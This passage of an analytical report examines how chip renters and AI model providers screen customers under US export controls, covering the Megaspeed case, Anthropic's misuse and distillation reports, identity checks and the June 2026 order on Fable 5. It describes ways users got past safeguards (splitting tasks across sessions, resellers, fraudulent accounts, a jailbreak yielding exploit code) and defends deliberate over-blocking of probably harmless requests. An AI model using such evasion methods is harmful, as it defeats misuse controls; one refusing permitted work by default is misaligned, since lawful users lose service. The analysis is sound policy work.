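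Each company in the chain knew something different. Megaspeed hardly needed to investigate Apex to see a link to Alibaba, because Apex's registered address was in a building that Alibaba leases. YTL DC South had to know how much power Megaspeed wanted, but not whose programs would use it. Nvidia was even further removed from the users. The Department of Justice (2026), in a joint statement with the Commerce Department, says that Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025. Speedmatrix ordered GB300s from Aivres a month later. Nvidia's refusal to deal with Megaspeed did not stop a server maker from taking Megaspeed's order for Nvidia hardware.

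Aivres has ownership ties to Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the Entity List since 2023. AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026; the headline figure is in Singapore dollars) reports that Nvidia told Reuters it was completing its checks on Aivres and did not plan to sell to the company.

The most serious allegation against Megaspeed is that it smuggled chips into China. An unnamed Indonesian official told Soeriaatmadja that investigators believed much of its hardware had gone there through Indonesia, possibly by private jet. Earlier in 2026, Indonesian police acting on an FBI request had searched the local subsidiary and found server racks, apparently still packed, but no chips. Bloomberg's *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reports that two Chinese firms installed Blackwell chips in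 a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang. None of this establishes that Megaspeed's chips reached China, because the police search did not show where they were and the Shanghai chips could have come from another supplier.

Bloomberg's earlier investigation found that Megaspeed's data centres did not seem to match the number of chips it had imported. An inspector could check for such a mismatch by comparing the electricity the sites used with what the chips would need. Assuming 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server, 136,000 chips would need about 204 megawatts, excluding cooling. Lower use than expected would not prove that chips had left the country, because they could be in a warehouse waiting for a building to open.

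Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Nvidia inspected its data centres several times and reported in 2025 that all the chips were there. Those inspections are weaker evidence than an independent audit would be, because Nvidia profited from the sales and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had a personal relationship with Alice Huang. Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to lead what CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) calls a "comprehensive census" of its chips. Singapore investigated Alice Huang and released her because it found no basis for prosecution, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026). It is still examining whether the company broke local law. The US Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation. Bot Mutiny had found no reports of charges against Megaspeed by 24 November.

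US investigators are also looking into who owns Megaspeed. If its ultimate parent were in China, exporters would have needed a licence to send it the chips. Nvidia maintains that Megaspeed has no Chinese shareholders. That could be true even if Alibaba funded most of the hardware and gained influence over the company as a result.

Apex bought computing power, but the records do not show who used the chips or whether anyone in China logged in. Even if Alibaba's engineers in Hangzhou used every chip, the rental would generally have been lawful at the time, so long as the chips stayed outside China and were not used for weapons or military-intelligence work. Alibaba says that Apex never diverted chips in violation of US restrictions.

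Better technology could settle whether chips were smuggled more easily than it could settle the other questions. The Institute for Security and Technology describes Nvidia software that can indicate which country some of the company's newer chips are operating in. Such location checks are accurate to within a few hundred miles, enough to tell Malaysia from Shanghai. They would not show who owned Megaspeed or who was logged in.

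### A rental in Malaysia

Chinese companies have also rented chips abroad without any suggestion of smuggling, as in Spring's contract with Nscale in Norway. Fortune (2025) describes another case, reported by the Wall Street Journal, in which Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data, used Nvidia chips in data centres there to build AI models, and planned to take the models home. Malaysia's government said it was checking the reports. On the reported facts, the rental was probably lawful under the US rules of the time.

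The provider in such a case could have had unusually good evidence of identity, since the customer's engineers were in the country and could show their passports, but it could not have tracked the models once they were in China.

The table below rates how well different companies can make each judgment. It assumes that the large cloud company employs its own investigators and data analysts, the small one does not, and the reseller rents its machines from another company.

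| Judgment | Large cloud company | Small cloud company | Reseller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal identity of a direct customer | Good | Good for a few large customers | Good |
| Ultimate parent, if the customer cooperates | Good | Fair, with outside help | Fair, with outside help |
| Control that the customer hides | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| Computing power used | Good on its own machines | Good on its own machines | Good for what it resells |
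| Training or inference | Good if undisguised, uncertain otherwise | Fair | Poor without the machine owner's data |
| Language model or recommender | Fair, if it can test a declaration | Poor to fair | Poor |
| What the finished model is for | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| Customer's total use across providers | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| Users behind a reseller | Poor without the reseller's records | Poor without the reseller's records | Good for its own customers, poor beyond them |

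## How AI developers screen the users of their models

A cloud provider usually can't learn what a customer will do with a finished model. A company that runs the model itself has better evidence, because users must describe what they want in order to get a useful answer. If the Singapore company opened an account with a model provider instead of renting chips, the provider could see whether the company was asking about shipping routes or missile guidance. But the provider would know less about who was asking, since an API account may require only an email address and a payment card.

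### What the requests reveal

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report on abuse of its Claude models, describes a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau. The manager used Claude to write emails asking for quotes on goods with civilian and military uses, including German-made instruments for measuring magnetic fields. The emails presented the buyer as working for an unnamed research organisation. The manager also had Claude write briefings in Russian that described the purchases as a way round European trade controls. A supplier would have seen only the emails, but Anthropic also had the briefings.

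Users' requests can also reveal events that an export inspector would rarely hear about. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket and then test-fired the rocket. The test apparently failed, and within hours the group asked Claude why. Anthropic's safeguards had blocked many but not all of the group's requests, partly because the group hid its purpose and split the work across sessions.

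A single request often reveals little. Each of the Moscow manager's supplier searches looked mundane on its own. In another case, a Chinese studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played thousands of invented people. No single conversation showed that users had been told they were talking to humans, so the provider had to look at the account's wider activity to notice the deception.

Even a user's full history of requests may not show what the work is for. One researcher used Claude to build a collection of venom toxins for developing painkillers, and the same collection could help someone design a paralysing agent. Anthropic's classifiers (automated systems that check requests) allowed this work by design. Anthropic concludes that in highly technical fields "it is not possible to reliably identify the intent of the user". It also reviewed 30 days of activity associated with hostile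 states' institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. So requests are good evidence of what a user is working on, but weaker evidence of how the user's employer will use the results.

### Why identity is harder

Anthropic could read one user's 200-page proposal for an anti-torpedo system intended for the Chinese navy, so investigators knew the end use in detail. The user claimed to be an equipment manufacturer in the US defence sector. Investigators thought the user was associated with a Chinese defence manufacturer but could not establish which one, so they did not know the end user.

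Anthropic linked nine accounts to a Russia-based team that was writing software for a swarm of attack drones. Eight of the accounts had been used only for ordinary freelance work, so a check on their holders would have found programmers with real clients.

Intermediaries also make users harder to identify. Customers can reach Claude through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and the cloud company may then hold the contract and billing records. Some business customers also use "zero data retention", under which the provider does not keep their prompts and answers. A platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic offers no service used zero retention to hide their questions. Zero retention protects legitimate trade secrets, but it also removes the evidence that gives a model provider its advantage over a cloud provider. BIS's ban on self-blinding probably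 does not cover a privacy option that a provider offers to all its business customers.

Resellers can put many people behind one account. Anthropic investigated one account that relayed requests for more than a dozen unrelated customers. It also found that Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, had been forwarding its own users' requests to Claude without telling them, almost 300,000 in ten days. One of these users, probably affiliated with the Chinese army, was analysing surveillance-camera records of a single person. This user, who believed that Kimi was doing the analysis, had never opened an account with Anthropic, so no check on Anthropic's account holders could have identified them.

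### Checks on the account

The first check is location. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each publish a list of countries where they offer their models, and none of the lists includes mainland China. Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) notes that ChatGPT is unavailable there. In July 2024 OpenAI also began blocking API traffic from places it does not support. The companies set these rules themselves, and the rules go further than US export law usually has. Providers check location mainly by IP address, which users can disguise, as many did in Anthropic's weapons and biology cases.

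Requiring a payment card and phone number makes it more expensive to open accounts in bulk. These checks show that someone controls the card or phone, but that person may not be the one using the model. Fraudulent networks have used stolen cards and false identities. They have also stolen API keys, the codes software uses to log in, from real customers who had already passed every check.

An identity document is stronger evidence, but companies ask for one only sometimes. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* explains that an individual may have to show a physical government photo ID and take a live selfie, while an organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number. A contractor, Persona, performs the check. Anthropic uses verification for certain capabilities, for routine checks, and when it sees signs of resale or access from an unsupported country. It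 bans flagged accounts that fail verification. In April 2025 OpenAI began asking organisations to verify themselves with a government ID before they used some of its advanced models through the API. One ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days, which made it harder for a reseller to reuse the same document for hundreds of accounts.

The companies' policies depend partly on facts that identity documents don't establish. Under Anthropic's policy, a Chinese citizen living in Canada may use Claude, but a Canadian working for a Chinese company's subsidiary may not use it for that company. Both could pass the same passport check, so Anthropic would also need to know whom they work for and who owns the employer.

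### A private ownership rule

Since September 2025, Anthropic has banned companies "more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions", wherever they operate (*Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*, 2025). Its main stated reasons are that Chinese law can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that a subsidiary abroad could use Claude to help its parent develop competing AI.

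Anthropic's rule resembles BIS's 50% rule but depends on where a customer's owner is headquartered rather than on whether the owner is on a list. If Spring is a ByteDance subsidiary, as the Financial Times reported, Anthropic's rule bars it whether or not either company is on the Entity List. A joint venture in which a Chinese company holds exactly 50% falls just outside Anthropic's numerical test, but Anthropic could still refuse it because the rule also covers any ownership structure that subjects a company to control from an unsupported region. A private company can be vaguer than a regulator here because a customer that breaks its rule loses its account rather than facing a government fine.

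Anthropic can check whether large customers comply with the rule as a cloud provider would, by asking for an ownership chart and comparing it with public registers. Checking a company that signs up online is much harder. The items that Anthropic tells organisations to have ready for verification do not include a share register or the name of a parent company. So for small customers, the rule probably works mostly as a promise by the customer and as a reason to close the account if Anthropic later finds that the promise was false.

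According to Anthropic, the Chinese AI developer MiniMax got around such rules by setting up a reseller through a shell company with no obvious links to it. The reseller offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and none of MiniMax's own. Anthropic infers that MiniMax wanted to collect customers' conversations as training data. The odd choice of products was better evidence than the shell company's formal papers, which might have revealed nothing.

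An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the ownership rule, which the company adopted voluntarily, would cost it low hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $5 billion at the time, so the loss was perhaps a few percent. The estimate doesn't show how much restricted use stopped, because a banned company may return through a reseller.

### Blocking a request or banning a user

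Once someone is using the model, the provider can use classifiers to check requests and answers during a conversation and stop the model from responding. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets these classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. This "safety margin" catches more of the dangerous requests and makes the safeguards harder to get round. Fable 5's margin is larger than that of any earlier Anthropic model. In June 2026 the company added a classifier that blocks one reported method of bypassing its safeguards in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more routine programming work.

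When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, Anthropic sends it to an older model, Opus 4.8. A lawful user who is flagged by mistake therefore gets a somewhat weaker answer. This is far less harmful than a cloud provider mistakenly refusing to rent to a lawful customer, so a model provider can tolerate many more false flags. The model provider also doesn't need to know who the user is. A bird flu researcher in an unsupported country spent weeks working with Claude, but the classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models limited the work to its weakest ones.

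Classifiers are less reliable when a user divides up a task. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian user who was developing malicious software, but was less consistent when the user spread the work over smaller sessions. Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the leading companies' layered monitoring had had "mixed success", and that the companies must balance preventing misuse against keeping their products easy to use.

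Human investigators look for connections between accounts, such as shared payment methods or the same unusual prompts, and try to establish who is behind them. They may then ban the whole group. A ban doesn't undo work the user has already done with the model. A consultant in Mali used Claude to help build a system that monitors about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. The system runs on local computers with a local model, so it kept working after Anthropic closed the account. Banned users can also return, as the operator of the life-science platform did within days of a ban in May 2026.

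Under American export law, a provider that learns its service may assist the weapons work covered by § 744.6 must stop or get a licence. This complicates screening, because a provider that investigates its users will learn of such a risk more often than one that keeps no record of their requests.

### How much copying got through

The most detailed public figures on detection concern distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model many questions and uses the answers to train its own model to respond similarly. Companies often distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but Anthropic's terms do not allow competitors to distill Claude.

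Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic made a similar accusation against Alibaba in June. According to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, that accusation covered 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June through more than 25,000 accounts.

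The September report covers campaigns by seven Chinese companies since February and counts exchanges for five of them.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
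| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

These come to about 190 million exchanges, more than eleven times the February total. Copying may not have grown that much, since some of the increase may reflect better detection. But the Alibaba figures suggest that detection did not stop the copying quickly. At least 122 million of the 151 million exchanges were not in the June count, so either they took place after 5 June or Anthropic had not detected them by then.

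The figures also help explain why the accounts were hard to spot. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account, which a limit on daily use could catch. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its users' requests through 5,380 accounts over ten days, or fewer than six a day per account, which is less than many honest users send.

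A provider has to compare accounts with each other to find ones like Moonshot's. In an example from the February post, a user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which is harmless by itself. But tens of thousands of variations on that prompt from hundreds of accounts, all testing the same narrow skill, suggest that someone is collecting training data. Resellers make the pattern harder to see by mixing such prompts with other customers' requests. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

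It is less clear how much copying took place before Anthropic noticed. Anthropic reports catching MiniMax's campaign while it was still active, before MiniMax released the model it was training, but doesn't specify in the post how many of the 13 million exchanges had already happened. Anthropic has found in its own research that distillation can bring significant gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. If that was true of these campaigns, many of the bans came too late to prevent the gains. Anthropic now also tries to make the outputs less useful to copy, for example by showing users a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text.

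OpenAI and Google have reported similar activity. In a February 2026 memo to the House committee on China, OpenAI described accounts linked to DeepSeek employees who were developing ways around its access restrictions. Mahmood drew on the memo in testimony to the same committee that April. Google also reported in February that a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts had targeted the reasoning of its Gemini models. Google's count covers only one campaign, so it can't be compared directly with Anthropic's totals, and Anthropic's larger numbers don't show that its models were easier to copy.

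Both companies also publish broader threat reports. OpenAI stated in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024. That figure counts the investigations OpenAI chose to publish, so it is of little use for estimating how many restricted users the company missed.

### Attribution and its critics

Anthropic based its February accusations on IP addresses, request metadata, the infrastructure behind the accounts and, in some cases, reports from other companies. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It compared MiniMax's activity with the company's published product plans, and saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

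This evidence is much stronger than an IP address alone, but Anthropic has described it without releasing the underlying records. Withholding them protects privacy, and publishing its methods could help people evade them. But without the records, outsiders can't check whether a cluster of accounts belonged to a laboratory, a reseller or several customers of the same reseller. Anthropic found requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi passing through accounts that Alibaba was using.

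The US government supports the accusations. In April 2026, the White House accused China of "industrial-scale" copying campaigns (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) issued a joint advisory alleging that six named companies had copied versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies may have intelligence that the developers lack, but they may also have relied on the developers' data, in which case their advisory would add little independent confirmation.

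Some of the advisory's details are puzzling. It dates DeepSeek's copying to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but its list of copied models includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of September 2025. It also alleges that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on significant amounts of data from Fable 5, which was available to the public for fewer than 20 days before Moonshot released K3 on 16 July 2026. Moonshot could have used such data in the last stages of training, but could hardly have used it for most of the training. The only company that Anthropic's September report describes as targeting Fable is Zhipu, which gave up. These details are a reason to treat the advisory's claims about particular models with caution, though they don't show that its accusations are false in general.

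When Anthropic made its February accusations, the three companies did not immediately respond, according to TechInformed. In July, China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the American claims as lacking "any actual evidence" and argued that American companies had distilled Chinese models too (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). It also cited the short interval between American and Chinese releases as evidence against copying. That argument has some force for K3 and Fable 5, but a developer copying an older model would not need to work so quickly. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that independent researchers also questioned the K3 accusation, citing the lack of evidence, and that some emphasised the model's technical innovations.

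The critics dispute both that a company used Claude through fraudulent accounts and that this use explains how good the company's model is. A provider's records can support the first claim quite well. Establishing the second would require knowing how the company trained its model, and the provider can see only part of that process. To screen its users, a provider needs to prove only the first claim.

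### Vetted access

For the most sensitive uses, providers have started to admit selected users instead of trying to exclude bad ones. Anthropic began Project Glasswing in April 2026 to let organisations use Claude Mythos Preview to find and repair software flaws. The project started with about 50 organisations, including large technology companies and others that maintain critical software, and Anthropic later announced that it would add about 150 more. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so its main protection is the choice of users.

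This makes identity much easier to judge, because Anthropic can examine some 200 organisations individually, which it could never do for millions of accounts. It can also judge purpose from an organisation's known work. For example, a company that maintains a web browser has an obvious reason to look for flaws in it. But admitting an organisation does not establish what each employee will do, and someone on the browser company's security team might sell a flaw.

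Selection also favours organisations that Anthropic already knows. An independent researcher in Kenya may have as good a purpose as a bank in New York but will find it harder to prove. OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, opened in February 2026 and partly addresses this by letting individual security workers apply and checking their identity. Companies can request access for a team. In April OpenAI announced an expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. At that size it can't investigate each person as closely as Anthropic can investigate a Glasswing partner, so it has to rely more on identity documents and on monitoring use.

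Anthropic wants to use vetted access for advanced biology too, after concluding that classifiers alone cannot separate beneficial from harmful work. It would combine safety filters with evidence about accounts and institutions, and keep enough data to identify misuse. But evidence about institutions can be ambiguous. The grant application for work on the chikungunya virus, which Anthropic blocked in May 2026, seemed to come from civilian researchers but described experiments at a military institute. Vetting would make the military connection easier to find, but someone would still have to decide whether it disqualified the researchers.

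### Privacy, commercial interest and appeals

A provider that judges purpose from requests has to read some of them or have software read them. Users may tell a model things they would never put in an export licence application. The people whose requests Moonshot forwarded had even less chance to object, since they had not agreed to Anthropic's terms. Anthropic says that Moonshot exposed these users' data. That is fair about the original transfer, but Anthropic's investigators still examined the data and published descriptions of what some of the users were doing.

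Identity checks create a separate set of records. TechRadar reported that some users worried about Anthropic storing their documents or using them for other purposes. Anthropic says that Persona holds the images, and that Anthropic doesn't train models on them and looks at them only when necessary, for example to review an appeal. Anthropic also discloses data when the law requires it. These assurances limit misuse by Anthropic but don't help much if users mainly fear that a government will demand their data or that someone will steal it from Persona.

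The companies also have a commercial interest in whom they accuse. Alibaba and Moonshot compete with Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares when it accused Alibaba. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, noted that Anthropic was asking the government for help against copying that export controls did not cover. Anthropic had argued in February that the copying strengthened the case for controls on chips. If investors and officials believe that Chinese models are good because of copying, they may think more highly of Anthropic's technology and of the controls it supports. Fortune (2026) discussed the February accusation alongside Anthropic's own $1.5 billion settlement with authors over pirated books.

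The providers reply that several companies have reported the same behaviour, and that they share technical evidence with each other and with the authorities. Agreement among American rivals is somewhat reassuring, but they all gain from the same conclusion. Self-interest can also improve detection. The agencies' advisory describes Chinese developers buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams. Heavy use of a flat-rate subscription can cost the provider more than the subscription brings in, so the provider has a financial reason to detect it. It has less reason to scrutinise a customer that pays full price and only occasionally asks about missiles.

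Anthropic's grounds for banning users include signing up from an unsupported location. Users who think their ban was a mistake can appeal by logging in and filling out a form. Anthropic (2026) reports 11.4 million bans, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 reversals between January and June 2026. Bans rose more than sixteenfold from the same months of 2025, when Anthropic (2025) reported 690,000.

About 11% of the appeals succeeded, up from 3% in the second half of 2025, when Anthropic reversed 1,700 bans on 52,000 appeals. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more accounts, or it may have reviewed appeals more generously. If 11% of all 11.4 million bans were wrong, that would be about 1.2 million wrongful bans, which is probably far too high because someone who runs thousands of fake accounts has little reason to appeal each one. But 42,000 is probably too low, since some lawful users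 will have given up or moved to another provider. The figures also combine every kind of violation, so they don't show how often Anthropic mistook a lawful customer for a restricted one.

Anthropic reviews these appeals itself. A customer who loses can often use a competitor's model, which limits the harm unless the companies share their suspicions. The agencies recommend that they share them, and that providers "subtly alter responses" to suspected copiers to make the copied data less useful. This could work well against a real copier, but a lawful research team that sends thousands of similar prompts might get worse answers without knowing that the provider suspected it, and so would have no reason to appeal.

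## Export controls on the models themselves

AI developers have mostly decided for themselves which countries and companies to exclude, but governments have also tried to control who gets a model. In January 2025 the United States restricted exports of model weights. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to keep two models away from foreign nationals, and in October 2026 China proposed limits on what its developers may send abroad. None of these measures depended mainly on the seller's judgment of how a customer would use the model.

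### The 2025 control on weights

In its last days in office, the Biden administration issued a rule called the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It dealt mostly with chips, but it also created an entry on the Commerce Control List, ECCN 4E091, for the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer would have needed a licence to send such weights to most of the world, with an exception for companies headquartered in the United States or certain close allies.

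Developers could have applied this threshold fairly easily, because they know how they trained their models. A common estimate of the operations needed for training is six times the number of weights the model uses for each word fragment, times the number of fragments in its training data. By this estimate, a model that uses 1.1 trillion weights per fragment and trains on 15 trillion fragments needs almost exactly 10^26 operations.

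Leading developers rarely sell copies of their best weights, so the control would mainly have affected where they host them. A company that wants to serve Brazilian customers from a data centre in São Paulo has to send a copy of the weights there. The exception would probably have applied if an American cloud provider owned the data centre, but the developer would have had to apply for a licence if the owner was Brazilian. Either way, the developer would have had to judge a business partner it was negotiating a contract with, which is much easier than judging someone who signs up online.

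The rule also added a red flag for cloud providers that train large models for foreign-owned customers, since such a customer might take the finished weights abroad. A provider can estimate the size of a training run from its own billing records. Reaching the threshold of 10^26 operations in 90 days takes about 32,500 H100s, or 70 million chip-hours, costing about $140 million at $2 an hour. Few customers buy that much, and a provider would have good commercial reasons to investigate them anyway. But a customer could do 60% of the training with one provider, save the partly trained model and finish it with another, and neither provider's records would show a run above the threshold.

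Anyone who releases model weights has to judge the recipient beforehand, because a mistake cannot be corrected afterwards. A model with 2 trillion weights takes up 2 terabytes if each weight is stored in 8 bits. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection, which is common in data centres, can copy that in about 27 minutes.

Suppose that 5% of the customers a provider accepts are restricted users. If they use the model through an API and the provider catches half of those remaining each month, each gets about two months of use on average. If they receive the weights instead, they can use the model for as long as it is worth running, say two years. Each mistake then gives a restricted user twelve times as many months of use. For the total harm to be no greater by this measure, restricted users could make up only about 0.4% of the customers who receive weights. The exporter would have to be that accurate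 without seeing any of the customers' requests, which are the best evidence a model provider has. This comparison still understates the harm from exporting weights, because a restricted user can give copies to others.

In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of the rule, BIS announced that it would not enforce it. BIS formally rescinded the rule in November 2026. There are therefore no penalties under 4E091 to learn from. The control would not have covered ordinary users of Fable 5 anyway because, as Mayer Brown points out, it applied to model weights and not to models as such.

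### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5 for selected partners in Project Glasswing. Amazon researchers then found a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of Amazon's report, and on 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an is-informed letter.

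According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story based on a copy of the letter, Lutnick required Anthropic "until further notice" to apply for an "individually-validated license" before any export, re-export or transfer of the two models, including deemed exports. He threatened civil and criminal penalties if the company did not comply.

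The letter had two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act that lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was § 744.22(b) of the EAR, the provision for is-informed letters about military-intelligence uses and users in certain countries. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report, names China and Russia among the countries that worried Lutnick.

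The letter identified a danger but gave little or no evidence for it. Anthropic complained that the letter contained no specific details of the national security concern, and that officials had described the bypass only verbally.

The restriction was far wider than the danger Lutnick cited. It covered every foreign national anywhere, so a nurse in Toronto needed a licence just as a Russian intelligence officer did. It is unclear whether it also covered green-card holders. Anthropic's statement says "any foreign national", which could include them, while Mayer Brown writes "any foreign person", a term the EAR defines to exclude permanent residents. Normally a company's lawyers would ask BIS about such a difference before acting.

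Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. HSF Kramer, a law firm, reports that the department gave it 90 minutes to comply, while Anthropic describes the order as taking effect immediately. Anthropic later said it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", so it suspended both models for all users.

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, "certain trusted partners" and those partners' foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic then restored Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The letter did not extend these exemptions to Fable 5, so some foreign nationals could again use Mythos 5, which has weaker safeguards, while Fable 5, the version for the general public, remained unavailable.

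That order makes sense if the government's main difficulty was not knowing who the users were. Officials could decide whether they trusted each organisation on a list, and they then accepted those organisations' foreign staff without deciding on each person separately. In effect, they replaced a rule about nationality with a list of approved users.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) puts the time offline at 18 days.

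### How much the shutdown shows

The order depended on users' citizenship, which does not reveal what they intend to do. Anthropic therefore did not have to judge how anyone would use Fable 5. A user's requests would not have settled whether the order applied, even if they made the user's purpose obvious. For this reason, the shutdown does not prove that model providers can't judge their customers.

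The 90-minute deadline makes the episode weak evidence even about whether providers can verify identity. Anthropic had described Fable 5 as a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Checking 200 million of them in that time would have required about 37,000 checks a second. Banks, which have verified customers for decades, could not have done this either unless they already had the information on file.

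The word "reliable" also matters. Suppose 100 million foreign users had tried to keep using the model and a quick check had stopped 99% of them. A million would still have got through, and each could have been a violation with a maximum civil penalty above $370,000. Anthropic could have used IP addresses to block most people abroad, but that would not have stopped foreign nationals in the United States or users with a virtual private network. Given these penalties, shutting off access for everyone was probably the only safe choice.

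Anthropic could in principle have used the following 18 days to readmit Americans as they proved their citizenship. Instead, it worked with the government to get the order lifted, so those weeks don't show how well a slower check would have worked. A fair test would require giving a provider several months to verify a known group of users, then counting how many foreigners it admitted and how many Americans it turned away.

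The order shows that a provider may be unable to comply with a rule that depends on information it has never collected. Before June, Anthropic's rules depended on where users were and who owned their employers, so it had little reason to ask about citizenship. A government that wants providers to distinguish users by some characteristic has to tell them early enough to start recording it.

Little evidence of nationality checks has emerged since then. HSF Kramer noticed that Anthropic changed its privacy policy during the shutdown to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality, "presumably in an effort to comply". The change allows the company to collect this data but does not show that it now has it for most users. Anthropic already asks some users for a government photo ID, but a driving licence would not show citizenship as a passport would. Someone with two nationalities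 could choose which passport to show, although the deemed-export rules are based on the most recent citizenship or permanent residency.

Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises both AI developers and their business customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. Customers may be better placed to run these controls. An engineering firm with 50 employees has its employees' papers on file and could tell Anthropic within a day which accounts belong to foreign nationals. Anthropic would then have to rely on the firm's word, as it already does for much of what it knows about ownership. This would not work for private individuals, who have no employer to vouch for them.

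The resolution of the dispute had nothing to do with nationality either. Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the technique in Amazon's report, offered officials more access to its models before release, and began drafting a common scale with other companies for rating how serious a bypass is. None of these measures identifies a user, which suggests that the government was mainly concerned about what the model would do for anyone who knew the technique. An American criminal could have used the bypass as easily as a foreign spy, and would have kept access even if Anthropic had applied the order correctly to every user.

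### Whether using a model is an export

Lawyers raised two kinds of objection to the order. The first was that a foreigner who types a question into a model on an American server does not cause an export, because the model stays on the server. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes Lutnick as extending laws on transfers of sensitive technology to the mere use of a model. That extension conflicted with the position BIS had taken since 2009 in its cloud opinions, which were still on its website.

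Mayer Brown also supports this objection by citing the Remote Access Security Act, the bill that would let BIS regulate remote use. The firm reasons that Congress would not need to grant this power if BIS already had it. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubt about a power an agency may already have.

It is also unclear what the exported item would be. The EAR defines "technology" as information required for the development, production or use of some other item. An instruction manual for a missile guidance system fits because the guidance system is the other item. According to Mayer Brown, Lutnick's letter did not identify any item for which Fable 5 was required. The EAR's definition mentions "models", but it has since at least 1996, so its drafters are very unlikely to have meant AI models that anyone can talk to.

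The other objection was that, even if BIS can control access to a model, it did so improperly. Section 744.22 is about military intelligence in particular countries, and Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for using it to require a licence for every foreigner, whatever their country or purpose. On 18 June, members of the House of Representatives asked whether the Commerce Department had completed the interagency and public-notice process that the statute requires before it identifies an emerging technology (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They also asked what facts supported the finding about military intelligence.

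The government has a better case than these objections suggest. Anthropic itself described Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 is the same model with stronger safeguards, so officials who heard that someone had bypassed them had reason to worry about what else a bypass would make possible. Mayer Brown, which criticizes the order's legal basis, accepts that the finding of a military-intelligence risk "has a factual basis in public record".

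Officials could also defend the order's wide reach. Anthropic could easily have formally complied with an order limited to Chinese and Russian military intelligence, because no such user lists that as their occupation. Anthropic later found an apparent Chinese defence worker who had claimed to work in the American defence industry. Under a narrow order, Anthropic would have had to search for such people among hundreds of millions of accounts while the bypass still worked.

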